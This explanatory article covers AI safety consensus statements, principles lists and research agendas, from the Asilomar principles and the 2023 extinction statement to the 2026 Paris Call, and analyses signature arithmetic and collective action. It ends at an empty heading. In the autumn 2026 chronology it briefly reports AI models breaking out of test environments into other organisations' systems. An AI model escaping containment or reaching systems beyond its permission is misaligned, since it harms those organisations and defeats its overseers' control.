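# Consensus statements and research programmes in AI safety

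## What consensus statements and research programmes are

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at preventing artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, failures in ordinary use, or developers losing control of a very capable system. Researchers disagree about which of these dangers is most pressing and what would help, but they still need to act together to persuade governments or divide up a large body of work. They do this mainly through consensus statements and research programmes. A consensus statement is a short text that many people sign to show that they share a view. In a research programme, separate groups work on different problems, using different methods, toward a common aim.

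People in the field disagree about what "safety" means. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to reserving the word for the risk of human extinction, since a biased system in law enforcement is also a safety matter for the people it affects. They describe a stereotyped split between "Ethics" researchers, who study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, and "Alignment" researchers, who worry about future systems whose goals humans fail to set or control. They attribute the split partly to disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control altogether. They also think the stereotypes fit badly, because members of each camp disagree among themselves and many people belong to neither. Anyone who drafts a text on "AI safety" is therefore writing for readers with different dangers in mind.

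### Who works on AI safety

Frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI systems, employ their own safety researchers in a range of roles. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request to the US government from employees of such companies, include those of a vice-president for AI safety and alignment at Google, a director of alignment and risk at Meta, and a research lead for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model) at Anthropic.

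The academics involved include computer scientists such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, along with some lawyers, economists and philosophers. Some academics also take jobs at AI companies. Anca Dragan and Dawn Song signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023 as professors at Berkeley, and signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 as vice-presidents at Google and Meta.

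Some non-profit groups do research, some campaign, and several do both. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute have organised most of the best-known statements. Bengio founded LawZero to do technical research, and Pause AI organises street marches.

Governments have set up institutes too. Britain's AI Security Institute dates from 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Canada's institute runs a research programme under Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis. Both signed an October 2026 open letter, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren't made, scientists warn*.

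### Four forms of agreement

A consensus statement is short enough that the people who publicly sign it, its signatories, can weigh every word. The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its organisers wanted to create common knowledge of expert concern, meaning that everyone knows the experts are worried and knows that everyone else knows it.

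Leaders who voice similar views on the same day have not made a consensus statement. On 30 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that the US government should have the power to temporarily halt advanced AI development. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Each side published its own essay, so readers have to judge how far the three men agree.

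A principles list is a set of general commitments that people endorse together. The standard example is the 23 Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, named after the Californian conference venue where participants agreed on them. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a more recent list from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, has seven named principles under its first heading alone. They include an off-switch for powerful systems, independent oversight, honesty from companies about what their systems can do, and a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. A separate consensus statement of October 2025 consists almost entirely of that prohibition. The main difficulty with lists is that someone who wants off-switches but thinks a prohibition premature cannot sign for one item and leave out the other.

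A research programme is a broad set of problems and methods that groups pursue separately under a common aim. When written down, it is called an agenda. The Singapore Consensus of 2025, for instance, sorts technical problems into assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy ones, and controlling them once they are in use. Its contributors agreed on which problems deserve study but left the answers open, so despite its title it is not a consensus statement in the sense above.

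In a joint assessment, appointed experts write a long report on what researchers agree on, what they dispute and how sure they are. The leading example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs and whose first full edition came out in January 2025. The United Nations has since created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. News reports leave out much of what these assessments contain. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* gives the UN panel's view one sentence, a warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI, and doesn't mention how confident the panel is or whether any member dissented.

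### How the forms compare

| Form | Length | What endorsing it commits a person to | Main audience | Where disagreement appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus statement | One sentence to about a page | Holding the stated view in public | Press, public, lawmakers | Outside the text: people decline to sign, or publish objections |
| Principles list | A few to several dozen short items | Holding all the items at once | Developers, lawmakers, public | Mostly outside the text; sometimes behind an item's loose wording |
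| Research programme | Several pages to a long report | Regarding the problems as worth study, with no duty to adopt a method | Researchers and funders | In the work, as groups choose rival problems and methods |
| Joint assessment | Often hundreds of pages | For its authors, standing behind a fair account of the evidence | Governments | In the text, beside estimates of confidence |

Longer documents do not necessarily involve more commitment. Someone who signs a one-sentence statement takes a public position that can be quoted back years later, while a researcher can contribute to a hundred-page agenda and go on working exactly as before. Neither has promised to do anything. Promises come from parties that control something, and they are the main new feature of the Paris Call, which six states and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. In the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée,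 2026), policymakers, researchers and developers undertake to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration too weak. The Call is a borderline case among the four forms because its signatories are institutions. The Dutch government's website lists it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) and labels it a "diplomatic statement".

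Organisers choose their audience partly by choosing who may sign. The Center for AI Safety sorted the signatories of its 2023 statement into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", so that a journalist could see at once how many specialists had joined. The same organisation is to deliver Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a 24-word call for a global slowdown, to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Anyone with an email address can sign this petition, and the form asks Americans for a postal code to send the signature to their representative. The petition relies on the number of signatories and their votes, rather than on expertise as the 2023 statement does. Organisations can also endorse statements. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the backing of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America, and much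 of its message is that such different groups agree.

The forms differ most in how they treat people who disagree. Readers can infer almost nothing from a missing name on a consensus statement, because the person may have objected, hesitated, or never been invited. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not join them in signing an open letter on containment in October 2026. Readers know part of the reason only because CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* also reports his view that the recent security incidents were mostly engineering failures. Critics of the March 2023 letter that asked for a pause in AI training likewise had to publish their objections elsewhere. *Pacing the Frontier* partly addresses this problem with a page of personal comments where signatories give their own reasons, but the page does not include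 anyone who refused to sign. A joint assessment may describe experts' disagreements in the report itself.

### Chronology

- January 2015: the Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter on robust and beneficial AI, with a document of research priorities.
- January 2017: participants at the Asilomar conference agree on 23 principles.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes a letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
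- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction risk.
- May 2025: researchers from several countries publish the Singapore Consensus on research priorities.
- September 2025: over 200 scientists and politicians issue the Global Call for AI Red Lines.
- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute publishes a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- March 2026: a coalition of organisations issues the Pro-Human AI Declaration.
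- July 2026: over 1,100 employees of frontier companies sign "Pacing the Frontier".
- 13 October 2026: around 400 scientists from 34 countries publish the letter on containment.
- 9 November 2026: six states and ten companies sign the Paris Call.
- November 2026: at least 80 researchers, executives and academics sign the "misanthropic statement" against Anthropic.

The number of people who have signed a statement can change from day to day. The headline of Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gives the count for 28 July, and a later copy of the signatory page lists 1,171 names.

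The texts vary in how much they demand, and the later ones are not always more demanding. The March 2023 letter made a specific request with a specific duration, while the extinction statement two months later contained no specific request. The signatories of the later Red Lines call wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI systems must never do and that people must never do with them. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, points out that Altman and Amodei, who had both backed the extinction statement, were not among them, and identifies the demand for binding rules as the crucial difference between the texts. That demand may well be why they were absent, although their absence does not prove it.

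The texts of autumn 2026 have narrower targets. The October letter responded to several cases in which AI models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The scientists asked developers to keep cyber-capable models disconnected from outside networks at first, and asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents. The "misanthropic statement" is about one company, Anthropic. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the Future of Life Institute's co-founder Max Tegmark, called the company reckless shortly before its shares began trading, as The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports. Such a statement still expresses a view its signatories share, but its opponents also work on AI safety.

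### Cohesion, dissent and divergence

The choice of form affects how well people in the field act together (cohesion), how freely they can disagree openly (dissent), and how far they pursue different approaches (divergence). Dissent and divergence are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. A researcher can sign every statement in the chronology and still work on a method that most other signatories consider hopeless (divergence), while another can criticise the statements in print and still run the same safety tests as everyone else (dissent).

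A consensus statement mainly helps cohesion, because lawmakers hear one request from many people at once and signatories can see who stands with them. It does little to limit divergence, because signing doesn't restrict anyone's research. It mainly harms dissent, because people can only sign or not sign, and onlookers tend to sort them accordingly. Bristow and colleagues consider this sorting a danger in itself. They argue that when opinions harden into two blocs, people stereotype one another more easily and the field loses its "surprising validators", people whose support for a position carries weight because nobody expected it. They also find that the Ethics and Alignment camps support many of the same policy proposals. A statement about those proposals could therefore attract signatories from both camps, while one about extinction will attract them mostly from one.

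In a research programme, by contrast, groups that doubt each other's methods can work side by side for years without resolving their disagreement, and the field keeps several approaches going in case the favourite fails. But the groups cannot easily make a single request to a government, because their agenda contains dozens of open problems. A joint assessment can include dissenting views in its text, but it takes a long time to draft and few people outside government will read it in full.

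Organisers can combine the forms. An early example is the 2015 letter, which recommended in a few paragraphs more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. An attached priorities document set out possible topics in economics, law and computer science, so an economist and a specialist in software verification could sign the same letter and do quite different work. However, readers cannot tell from a signature whether the signatory agreed with the attachment or had read it. The scientists behind the October 2026 letter combined the forms more loosely, asking for containment rules and more safety research in one text. The parties to the Paris Call signed first, with the technical work of agreeing on common standards and evaluation methods to follow.

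## Writing a text that many people can sign

A signature covers the whole text, so someone who accepts nine of its ten claims must either put up with the tenth or not sign. Each claim the drafters add therefore risks losing signatures, though it loses fewer if the people who object to it already objected to other claims in the text.

### The arithmetic of added claims

Suppose that 90% of the people an organiser approaches accept each claim in a draft, that their views on different claims are independent, and that nobody signs without accepting every claim. The share who accept all *n* claims, and so might sign, is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 81% for two claims, 59% for five and 35% for ten.

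Acceptance of one claim need not be independent of acceptance of another. Suppose each claim in a text has 90% support. If the same tenth of people reject every claim, perhaps because they think all talk of AI risk is overblown, then 90% still accept the whole text, however many claims it contains. If a different tenth rejects each claim, a text with five claims loses half its potential signatories, and a text with ten loses all of them.

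| Claims in the text | Same people reject every claim | Rejections are independent | Rejections spread as widely as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0% |
| 23 | 90% | 9% | 0% |

Objections to claims on the same subject probably overlap a good deal, so adding a second claim about safety testing to a first should lose few more signatories. But a drafter who combines claims on different subjects, such as extinction and discrimination, hoping to please both the Alignment and the Ethics camps, may lose the firmest members of each.

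The popularity of each claim matters as much as the number of claims. If 90% of people accept each of ten independent claims, only about 35% accept all ten, which is fewer than would sign a single demand that 40% accept. A drafter who wants more signatures can therefore cut claims or loosen their wording until fewer people object. The 2017 Asilomar principles are a long list that relies mostly on loose wording, while the 2023 extinction statement keeps very few claims.

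### Twenty-three principles at Asilomar

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the institute's staff used other people's reports to compile a long list of views on how society should manage AI, then condensed it by looking for overlaps. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the list heavily in response. At the conference, small groups went through the principles one at a time. They wrote several new ones, improved others, and sometimes produced competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed everyone on every version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

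Gizmodo reported that the discussions were often contentious. The participants had little in common professionally and included engineers, physicists, economists, philosophers and legal scholars. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended and who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, called the meeting a standard-setting exercise in a field with "no cohesive identity".

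The 90% rule applied to each principle separately, so it does not show how many participants agreed with the whole list. If every principle had exactly 90% support and the answers were independent, only about 9% of participants would have agreed with all 23. This figure is only an illustration, because the answers were surely not independent and some principles must have had nearly unanimous support. It also changes greatly with the level of support. If the answers were independent, about half the participants would have agreed with everything at 97% support per principle, and roughly nine in ten at 99.5%. With exactly 90% support for each principle, the average participant would have rejected 2.3 of them, whether or not the answers were independent.

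Thousands of people still signed the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). An older tally on its signature page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, and the current counter stands at 5,720. Many of them probably signed despite reservations about a few of the 23 principles, so the assumption that people sign only what they fully accept is too strict for a long list. The organiser therefore loses fewer signatures than the arithmetic implies, but readers cannot tell which principles a given signatory had reservations about.

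The Future of Life Institute interviewed some signatories of its Asilomar AI Principles, and two of them supported the same principle for different reasons. The principle, "Capability Caution", begins "There being no consensus" and advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it because, as a scientist, he opposes unjustified assumptions of any kind. But it bothered him because he took it to imply that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, and he was far more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville supported the principle because cryptography researchers plan for the worst case, and he thought AI safety researchers should likewise assume that AI will become as capable as possible. Although the two men disagree about what deserves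 attention, the drafters got both to endorse the principle by making the lack of consensus about AI's future capabilities the reason not to assume a limit.

Other principles attracted support because their terms were broad. The first principle sets "beneficial intelligence" as the goal of AI research. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who took part, told Gizmodo that he hoped people would interpret this in many ways. He considered the vagueness a strength at such an early stage, provided that developers thought about the consequences of their tools at all. Lin was less comfortable with it. He remembered a lot of talk at the conference about aligning AI with human values but little about which values, and he pointed out that an AI system perfectly aligned with the wrong values would be a terrible technology.

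Many of the principles also leave out who should act. Participants agreed that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided", and that systems able to improve themselves must be subject to "strict safety and control measures", without naming a government, company or laboratory responsible for doing so. People accept a duty more easily when it might fall on somebody else. The list also had no provision for enforcement, so a developer could ignore it without penalty. Lin thought norms could work without such a provision. His example was the United States, which had never joined the Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel landmines but, he said, kept to it anyway because breaking such a strong norm would be politically damaging. But the treaty prohibits a particular weapon, so other countries can see when someone breaks it, whereas it is much harder to tell whether a developer is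 failing to pursue beneficial intelligence.

### Twenty-two words on extinction

David Krueger, then an AI professor at Cambridge, first proposed the statement of May 2023, according to CNN (2023). Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should rank as a priority for the whole world, along with other dangers to entire societies, including pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble, the Center for AI Safety explained that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that it wanted to open up discussion and create common knowledge.

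*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that the organisers first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, and that it then spread to the major AI companies, where some employees signed. Roose counted more than 350 signatories on the day of publication, and Time later put the number above 500. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing also signed, as did the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and a US congressman.

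Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement left out remedies because he wanted to unite experts who might disagree about the nature of the risks or how to prevent them, and because pushing for "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message. In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, Meyer (2023) reported his further arguments that longer statements tend to bury their main point and that people might object to small details. Such objections could leave few people willing to sign. If 90% of experts accepted each of 30 interventions independently, about 4% would accept them all.

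The pause letter of March 2023 is a rough comparison. According to KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*, leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign it and rejected its call for a voluntary pause. Two months later, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed the short statement. Altman had complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Meyer remarked that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced, but that it left out the call for a pause.

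Dropping the demand very likely helped bring these people in, but the two texts also had different organisers, and the public argument about AI had moved on in the meantime. Hinton, for example, had left Google in May so that he could speak freely. The shorter text did not attract everybody. Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, who had signed the March letter, were not on the May list at its launch, and neither was anyone from Meta. Removing details can win over people who object to them, but anyone who rejects the one remaining claim will still refuse to sign.

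The short statement did not attract more signatories overall than the March letter, which had over 1,000 by the end of May and eventually more than 31,000. The Center for AI Safety sought particular signatories and verified them by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

Even this 22-word statement contains more than one claim. Accepting it as written means accepting that AI poses some risk of human extinction, that people can reduce this risk, and that doing so deserves an effort comparable to the effort against pandemics and nuclear war. The drafters assert only the last claim outright and assume the other two, so those are easy to overlook. Two days after the launch, the security technologist Bruce Schneier explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed because he put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear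 weapons, and thought equal effort was "a really low bar". He did not believe that AI could cause human extinction. After seeing the headlines, he realised he should have focused on the word "extinction", and decided he should learn not to sign group statements.

### What the critics of the short statement wanted

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan (2023) criticised the statement for naming no action. They argued that experts should spend less time on what people should worry about and more on what they should do. They also thought that the signatories had not accepted what the statement implied. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. The three critics suspected that most signatories thought the danger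 was further off, in which case more urgent risks should come first.

The first half of that dilemma is stronger than the second. A danger can be years away and still need work now, if the work itself takes years. But the critics were right that the sentence doesn't help readers choose between the two interpretations. It gives no date or probability, so people with very different expectations could sign it. Meyer suggested that the lack of detail attracted executives such as Altman and Amodei because they could advertise the power of their technology without accepting any limit on it, but he offered no evidence about their motives. John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, told the Columbia Journalism Review that such warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the downsides of AI seriously and begin working out how to manage it.

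Other critics said the statement drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should be concerned with what corporations were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the hostile AI in the Terminator films. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that the Distributed AI Research Institute recirculated its reply to the March letter on the day of the launch. In it, the institute's researchers argued that the harms come from people and companies deploying automated systems, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Lazar and colleagues added that "risk from AI" suggests a machine acting on its own, although a reckless or malicious person using AI could do serious damage much sooner.

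Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice is "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'". He thought it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and equally reckless to ignore them. The two concerns are compatible, and Schneier held both, signing the statement while agreeing with Lazar and colleagues about urgency. But the critics mostly argued that newspapers and legislatures have limited attention, and that the statement used up some that would otherwise have gone to biased or exploitative systems. This is a factual claim that Hendrycks's reply doesn't answer, and the critics gave no measurements to support it.

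In its press release, the Center did call it crucial to address the negative impacts that people were already feeling. Including that sentence in the statement might have satisfied some of the critics, but everybody else would have had one more claim to accept.

### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

Legal and political theorists studied this kind of bargain long before there were statements about AI. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing, or saying nothing, about why. For example, two judges might strike down the same law, one because it violates a right and the other because it does more harm than good, without either having to persuade the other.

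The philosopher John Rawls had a related idea, the overlapping consensus. He asked how a society could be stable when its members hold conflicting religious and moral doctrines. He answered that they could all endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons from their own doctrine. A believer might support freedom of conscience because they think forced faith is worthless to God, while an atheist might support it out of respect for individual autonomy.

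Rawls was looking for shared general principles to support a whole political order, whereas Sunstein was mainly interested in particular decisions that people can reach even when they share no principles. The Asilomar list is closer to Rawls's model, since its principles are general and people from different professions endorsed them from their own points of view. A treaty banning one weapon would be closer to Sunstein's. The extinction statement fits neither model well, because it omits the reasons and most of the decision.

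In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that people working on AI policy should make such agreements deliberately. They describe a division between near-term and long-term concerns, which is much the same as the split between the Ethics and Alignment camps. Stix had some experience of getting a mixed group to agree, as she was coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI at the time. She and Maas consider an incompletely theorized agreement suitable when a shared practical problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement looks intractable, meaning that no decisive answer is likely soon or that people lack the time to argue everything through.

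Their case assumes that a community has more influence on policy when it presents a united front, and they support this assumption with historical examples. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left nanotechnology with a crude public image, and researchers arguably missed a chance to engage politicians with its responsible development. By contrast, biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to set shared standards for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed closely on concrete policy goals and cultivated contacts with both American officials and Soviet scientists. Their efforts helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting these systems.

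These cases make the assumption plausible but don't test it. Stix and Maas chose them as illustrations, and the missile scientists had good connections as well as a common position, so it is hard to know how much the common position contributed. Their list of policies that both camps could support is more persuasive. Someone worried about fraud and disinformation might want researchers to think harder before publishing work that others could misuse, and so might someone worried about the open development of very advanced AI. Both might also support restrictions on opaque systems that steer what people see and believe, the first to protect citizens' independence today and the second to stop one generation from fixing its values on all later ones. They could support either policy without agreeing about how capable AI will become.

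### Three limits

Stix and Maas admit that these agreements can be brittle. Because the parties don't discuss their underlying reasons, they never find out when they would stop agreeing. Suppose both camps back a rule of caution in releasing powerful models, and a company then offers a much more capable model with excellent filters against disinformation. The people who feared disinformation may be satisfied, while those who feared the capability itself will be more alarmed. Each side could accuse the other of abandoning the agreement, and the text would not show which was right.

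An agreement can also end a useful debate too early. If the two camps settle quickly on one policy, they may never have the discussion that would have led both to prefer another. People can also misjudge which disagreements are intractable. Stix and Maas describe such an agreement as a stopgap. They acknowledge that recommending one assumes that AI policy is urgent and that the theoretical disputes will not end soon, and that others might contest both assumptions.

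The remaining danger is that the parties agree only on a vague phrase instead of a policy, such as a certification scheme with specified safety tests. If a declaration says only that developers should ensure responsible AI development, developers can interpret it as they like. Stix and Maas write that the parties have then stopped discussing their disagreements openly and still have no policy. Stix and Maas advise tying every agreement to concrete, actionable goals.

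This advice conflicts with Hendrycks's. He left out remedies to keep signatories, while Stix and Maas want them included because an agreement without remedies changes little. They differ partly because their texts have different purposes. A drafter who mainly wants to show that many experts are worried can leave out policy, but one who wants a law has to propose it. Some later organisers tried to combine a remedy with broad support by making a single request in widely acceptable terms. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees asked the US government for a way to pace AI, and the superintelligence statement of October 2025 combined one prohibition with two loosely worded conditions for lifting it. A single request avoids losing signatories over a long list of demands, but people can still support it for reasons as varied as before.

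### One conclusion, three reasons

The theory of judgment aggregation, which Christian List and Philip Pettit formalized in 2002, deals with how a group can combine its members' judgments on connected questions. Members can agree on a conclusion without sharing the views behind it.

Three people are considering whether governments should require outside testing of frontier models before release. They agree that any one of three dangers would justify the requirement, and that it would not be worthwhile if none of the dangers were real. Each believes in a different danger and considers the other two exaggerated.

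| | Models could help people build weapons | Models could escape human control | Models could treat people unfairly on a large scale | Require outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security analyst | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Alignment researcher | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Civil rights lawyer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No (2 to 1) | No (2 to 1) | No (2 to 1) | Yes (3 to 0) |

If the three vote on the conclusion, they support testing unanimously. If they vote on the dangers first and base their decision on the results, they reject all three dangers and have no grounds for testing. The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent, because the majority favours testing while denying every reason for it.

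List and Pettit proved that when questions are logically connected, no voting rule that counts everyone equally and treats every question in the same way can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments for every possible combination of individual views. A group therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements. The organisers of a consensus statement give up completeness by publishing the conclusion and leaving the group without a position on the reasons.

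In the example about testing, the members agree on the whole but on none of the reasons. A list of principles can have the opposite problem, where every principle passes but nobody accepts the whole list. For example, if three people vote on three principles and each rejects a different one, every principle passes by two to one. A 90% threshold makes this much less likely, but it can still happen with ten or more principles, and the Asilomar list had 23.

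### What a reader can infer from the text

A reader who sees the three names under a call for outside testing can infer that all three signatories support it, but not that even two of them believe in the same danger. Citing the text as evidence that experts expect models to escape human control would be a mistake, because two of the three deny that this will happen.

The text also doesn't show what the signatories would support next. The analyst will want tests for help with weapons, and the lawyer will want tests for discrimination. When someone has to write the rules, the three may find that they have been asking for different things under the same name. But because their reasons differ, the coalition would not lose everyone if one reason proved wrong, as it would if they all shared that reason. If new evidence showed that models give no real help to weapon builders, the analyst would drop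 out, but the other two would still support the conclusion.

Readers also have to be careful about what they conclude from signatures on real statements. The wording of the 22 words did not stop Schneier from accepting them on a reading that left out the risk of extinction. The Center's press release, however, described the signatories as a coalition that was establishing the risk of extinction as one of the world's most important problems. They had not signed the press release, and at least one of them disagreed with that description. The safest inference is that each person was willing to stand behind the statement as they understood it. To learn how they understood it, readers have to look at what they wrote or said elsewhere, such as the interviews in which Weld and Yampolskiy explained why they supported the same principle.

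## What a public signature does and what it shows

Few statements come with interviews of their signatories, so most readers have only a text and a list of names. The signatories' colleagues learn from the list who in their field will hold the view openly, and that may change what they are willing to say or sign.

### From private worry to common knowledge

Suppose that eight of the ten researchers in a laboratory worry about how fast their work is moving, but each keeps quiet because they take their colleagues' silence for confidence. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but believe that most of the others do not. It can arise without anyone lying, and it can last for years because each worried person's silence gives the others more reason to keep quiet.

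Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thought many people were in this position in early 2023. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, interviewed him six months after the institute's pause letter. Tegmark said people had a lot of "pent up anxiety" about AI but were afraid they would be branded Luddites if they expressed it. His main aim, he said, had been to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down. By then the letter had failed to produce a pause, so he had a motive to describe its aim this way. But the Center for AI Safety gave much the same reason for its extinction statement on the day it came out.

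An organiser could correct the researchers' mistake by privately emailing each of them that eight of the ten are worried, but that might not be enough to make them act together. Suppose two of them, Ana and Ben, will each complain to management only if sure that the other will too. Ana learns that Ben is worried, but Ben doesn't know that she is too. He will stay silent, and Ana can work this out, so she stays silent as well. Then a friend privately tells Ben that Ana is worried. Now each knows that the other is worried, but Ana doesn't know about the friend's message, so she still expects Ben to say nothing. Another private message could tell her, but then Ben wouldn't know that she had received it, and the same problem would arise with every further message.

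If Ana and Ben both sign a list that everyone in the laboratory reads, all these doubts disappear at once, and their worry becomes common knowledge. The philosopher David Lewis used this idea in 1969 to explain conventions such as driving on one side of the road, which works because each driver can rely on what the others expect. People probably don't reason through more than two or three levels of who knows what about whom. Even so, a researcher can assume that a colleague has heard of a well-known list, but not that they have heard a rumour.

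### How one person can change the number of signatures

People who will sign a statement only after others have signed must wait for one another. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of such situations in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His example was a riot, but the model also applies to a petition.

A person's threshold is the number of names they need to see on a statement before they sign it. In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 signs first. The person with threshold 1 now sees one name and signs, which makes two names, enough for the person with threshold 2. The chain continues until all 100 have signed.

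If the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, the first person still signs, but nobody else will sign a list with only one name on it. The petition ends with one signature, although the other 99 people have the same thresholds as before and the average has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Let N(k) be the number of people whose threshold is k or lower. When such a list has k names, N(k) people are willing to be on it, so the list grows while N(k) is larger than k and stops at the first k where the two are equal.

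| Names on the list (k) | People willing to sign, original group | People willing to sign, changed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1, so the list stops here |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |

One more signature would be enough to bring in the whole changed group. If the organiser persuades any other member to sign regardless of how many others have, the list has two names, both people with threshold 2 join, and everyone else follows.

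Organisers can get past this kind of gap by collecting names before they publish. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the Future of Life Institute personally contacted hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before it released the pause letter. The letter had more than 1,000 names when the press first reported it, so even someone who wanted several hundred others to go first could sign immediately. Real thresholds also depend on who has signed. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Struckman and Kupiec that he expected the letter to have a public impact because of its main signatories.

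The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of opinion. In the example, two groups have almost identical attitudes, but one produces 100 signatures and the other produces one. A short list may mean that few people agree with the text, or that nobody was willing to be the second to sign.

### Signing on condition that others sign

An organiser who knows people's thresholds doesn't have to wait for one signature to prompt the next. When Tegmark was promoting the superintelligence statement of October 2025, he said that someone at a leading AI company would have signed but feared the professional consequences. He invited anyone with this worry to email him a promise to sign if a certain number of colleagues at the same company did too. They could choose the number, and he would hold their names until enough colleagues had joined. Some crowdfunding sites work in a similar way, charging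 donors only if a project reaches its target.

Suppose eight employees of one company send him such promises. Six will sign if at least five colleagues do, and the other two require at least ten. Each has only seven colleagues on the list, so the two who require ten drop out. The remaining six still have five colleagues each, so Tegmark can publish their names. Without his offer, none of the six would have signed, because none was willing to go first. The same method would produce all 100 signatures in the changed version of Granovetter's example, since even the person with threshold 99 would have 99 co-signers.

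However, the six employees in this example have just enough colleagues to meet their conditions. If one changes their mind, the other five have only four colleagues each, and nobody will sign. They also have to trust the organiser with their names, even though they are afraid of their employer's reaction. Conditional signing ensures that nobody signs alone, but the employer can still object to all six. One OpenAI employee disagreed with the superintelligence statement and would not sign it, but publicly encouraged colleagues who agreed with it to sign, and predicted that they would suffer no professional harm. If the prediction was right, some of the people who kept quiet had misjudged their employer, but one colleague's prediction gave them little protection.

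### The pause letter of March 2023

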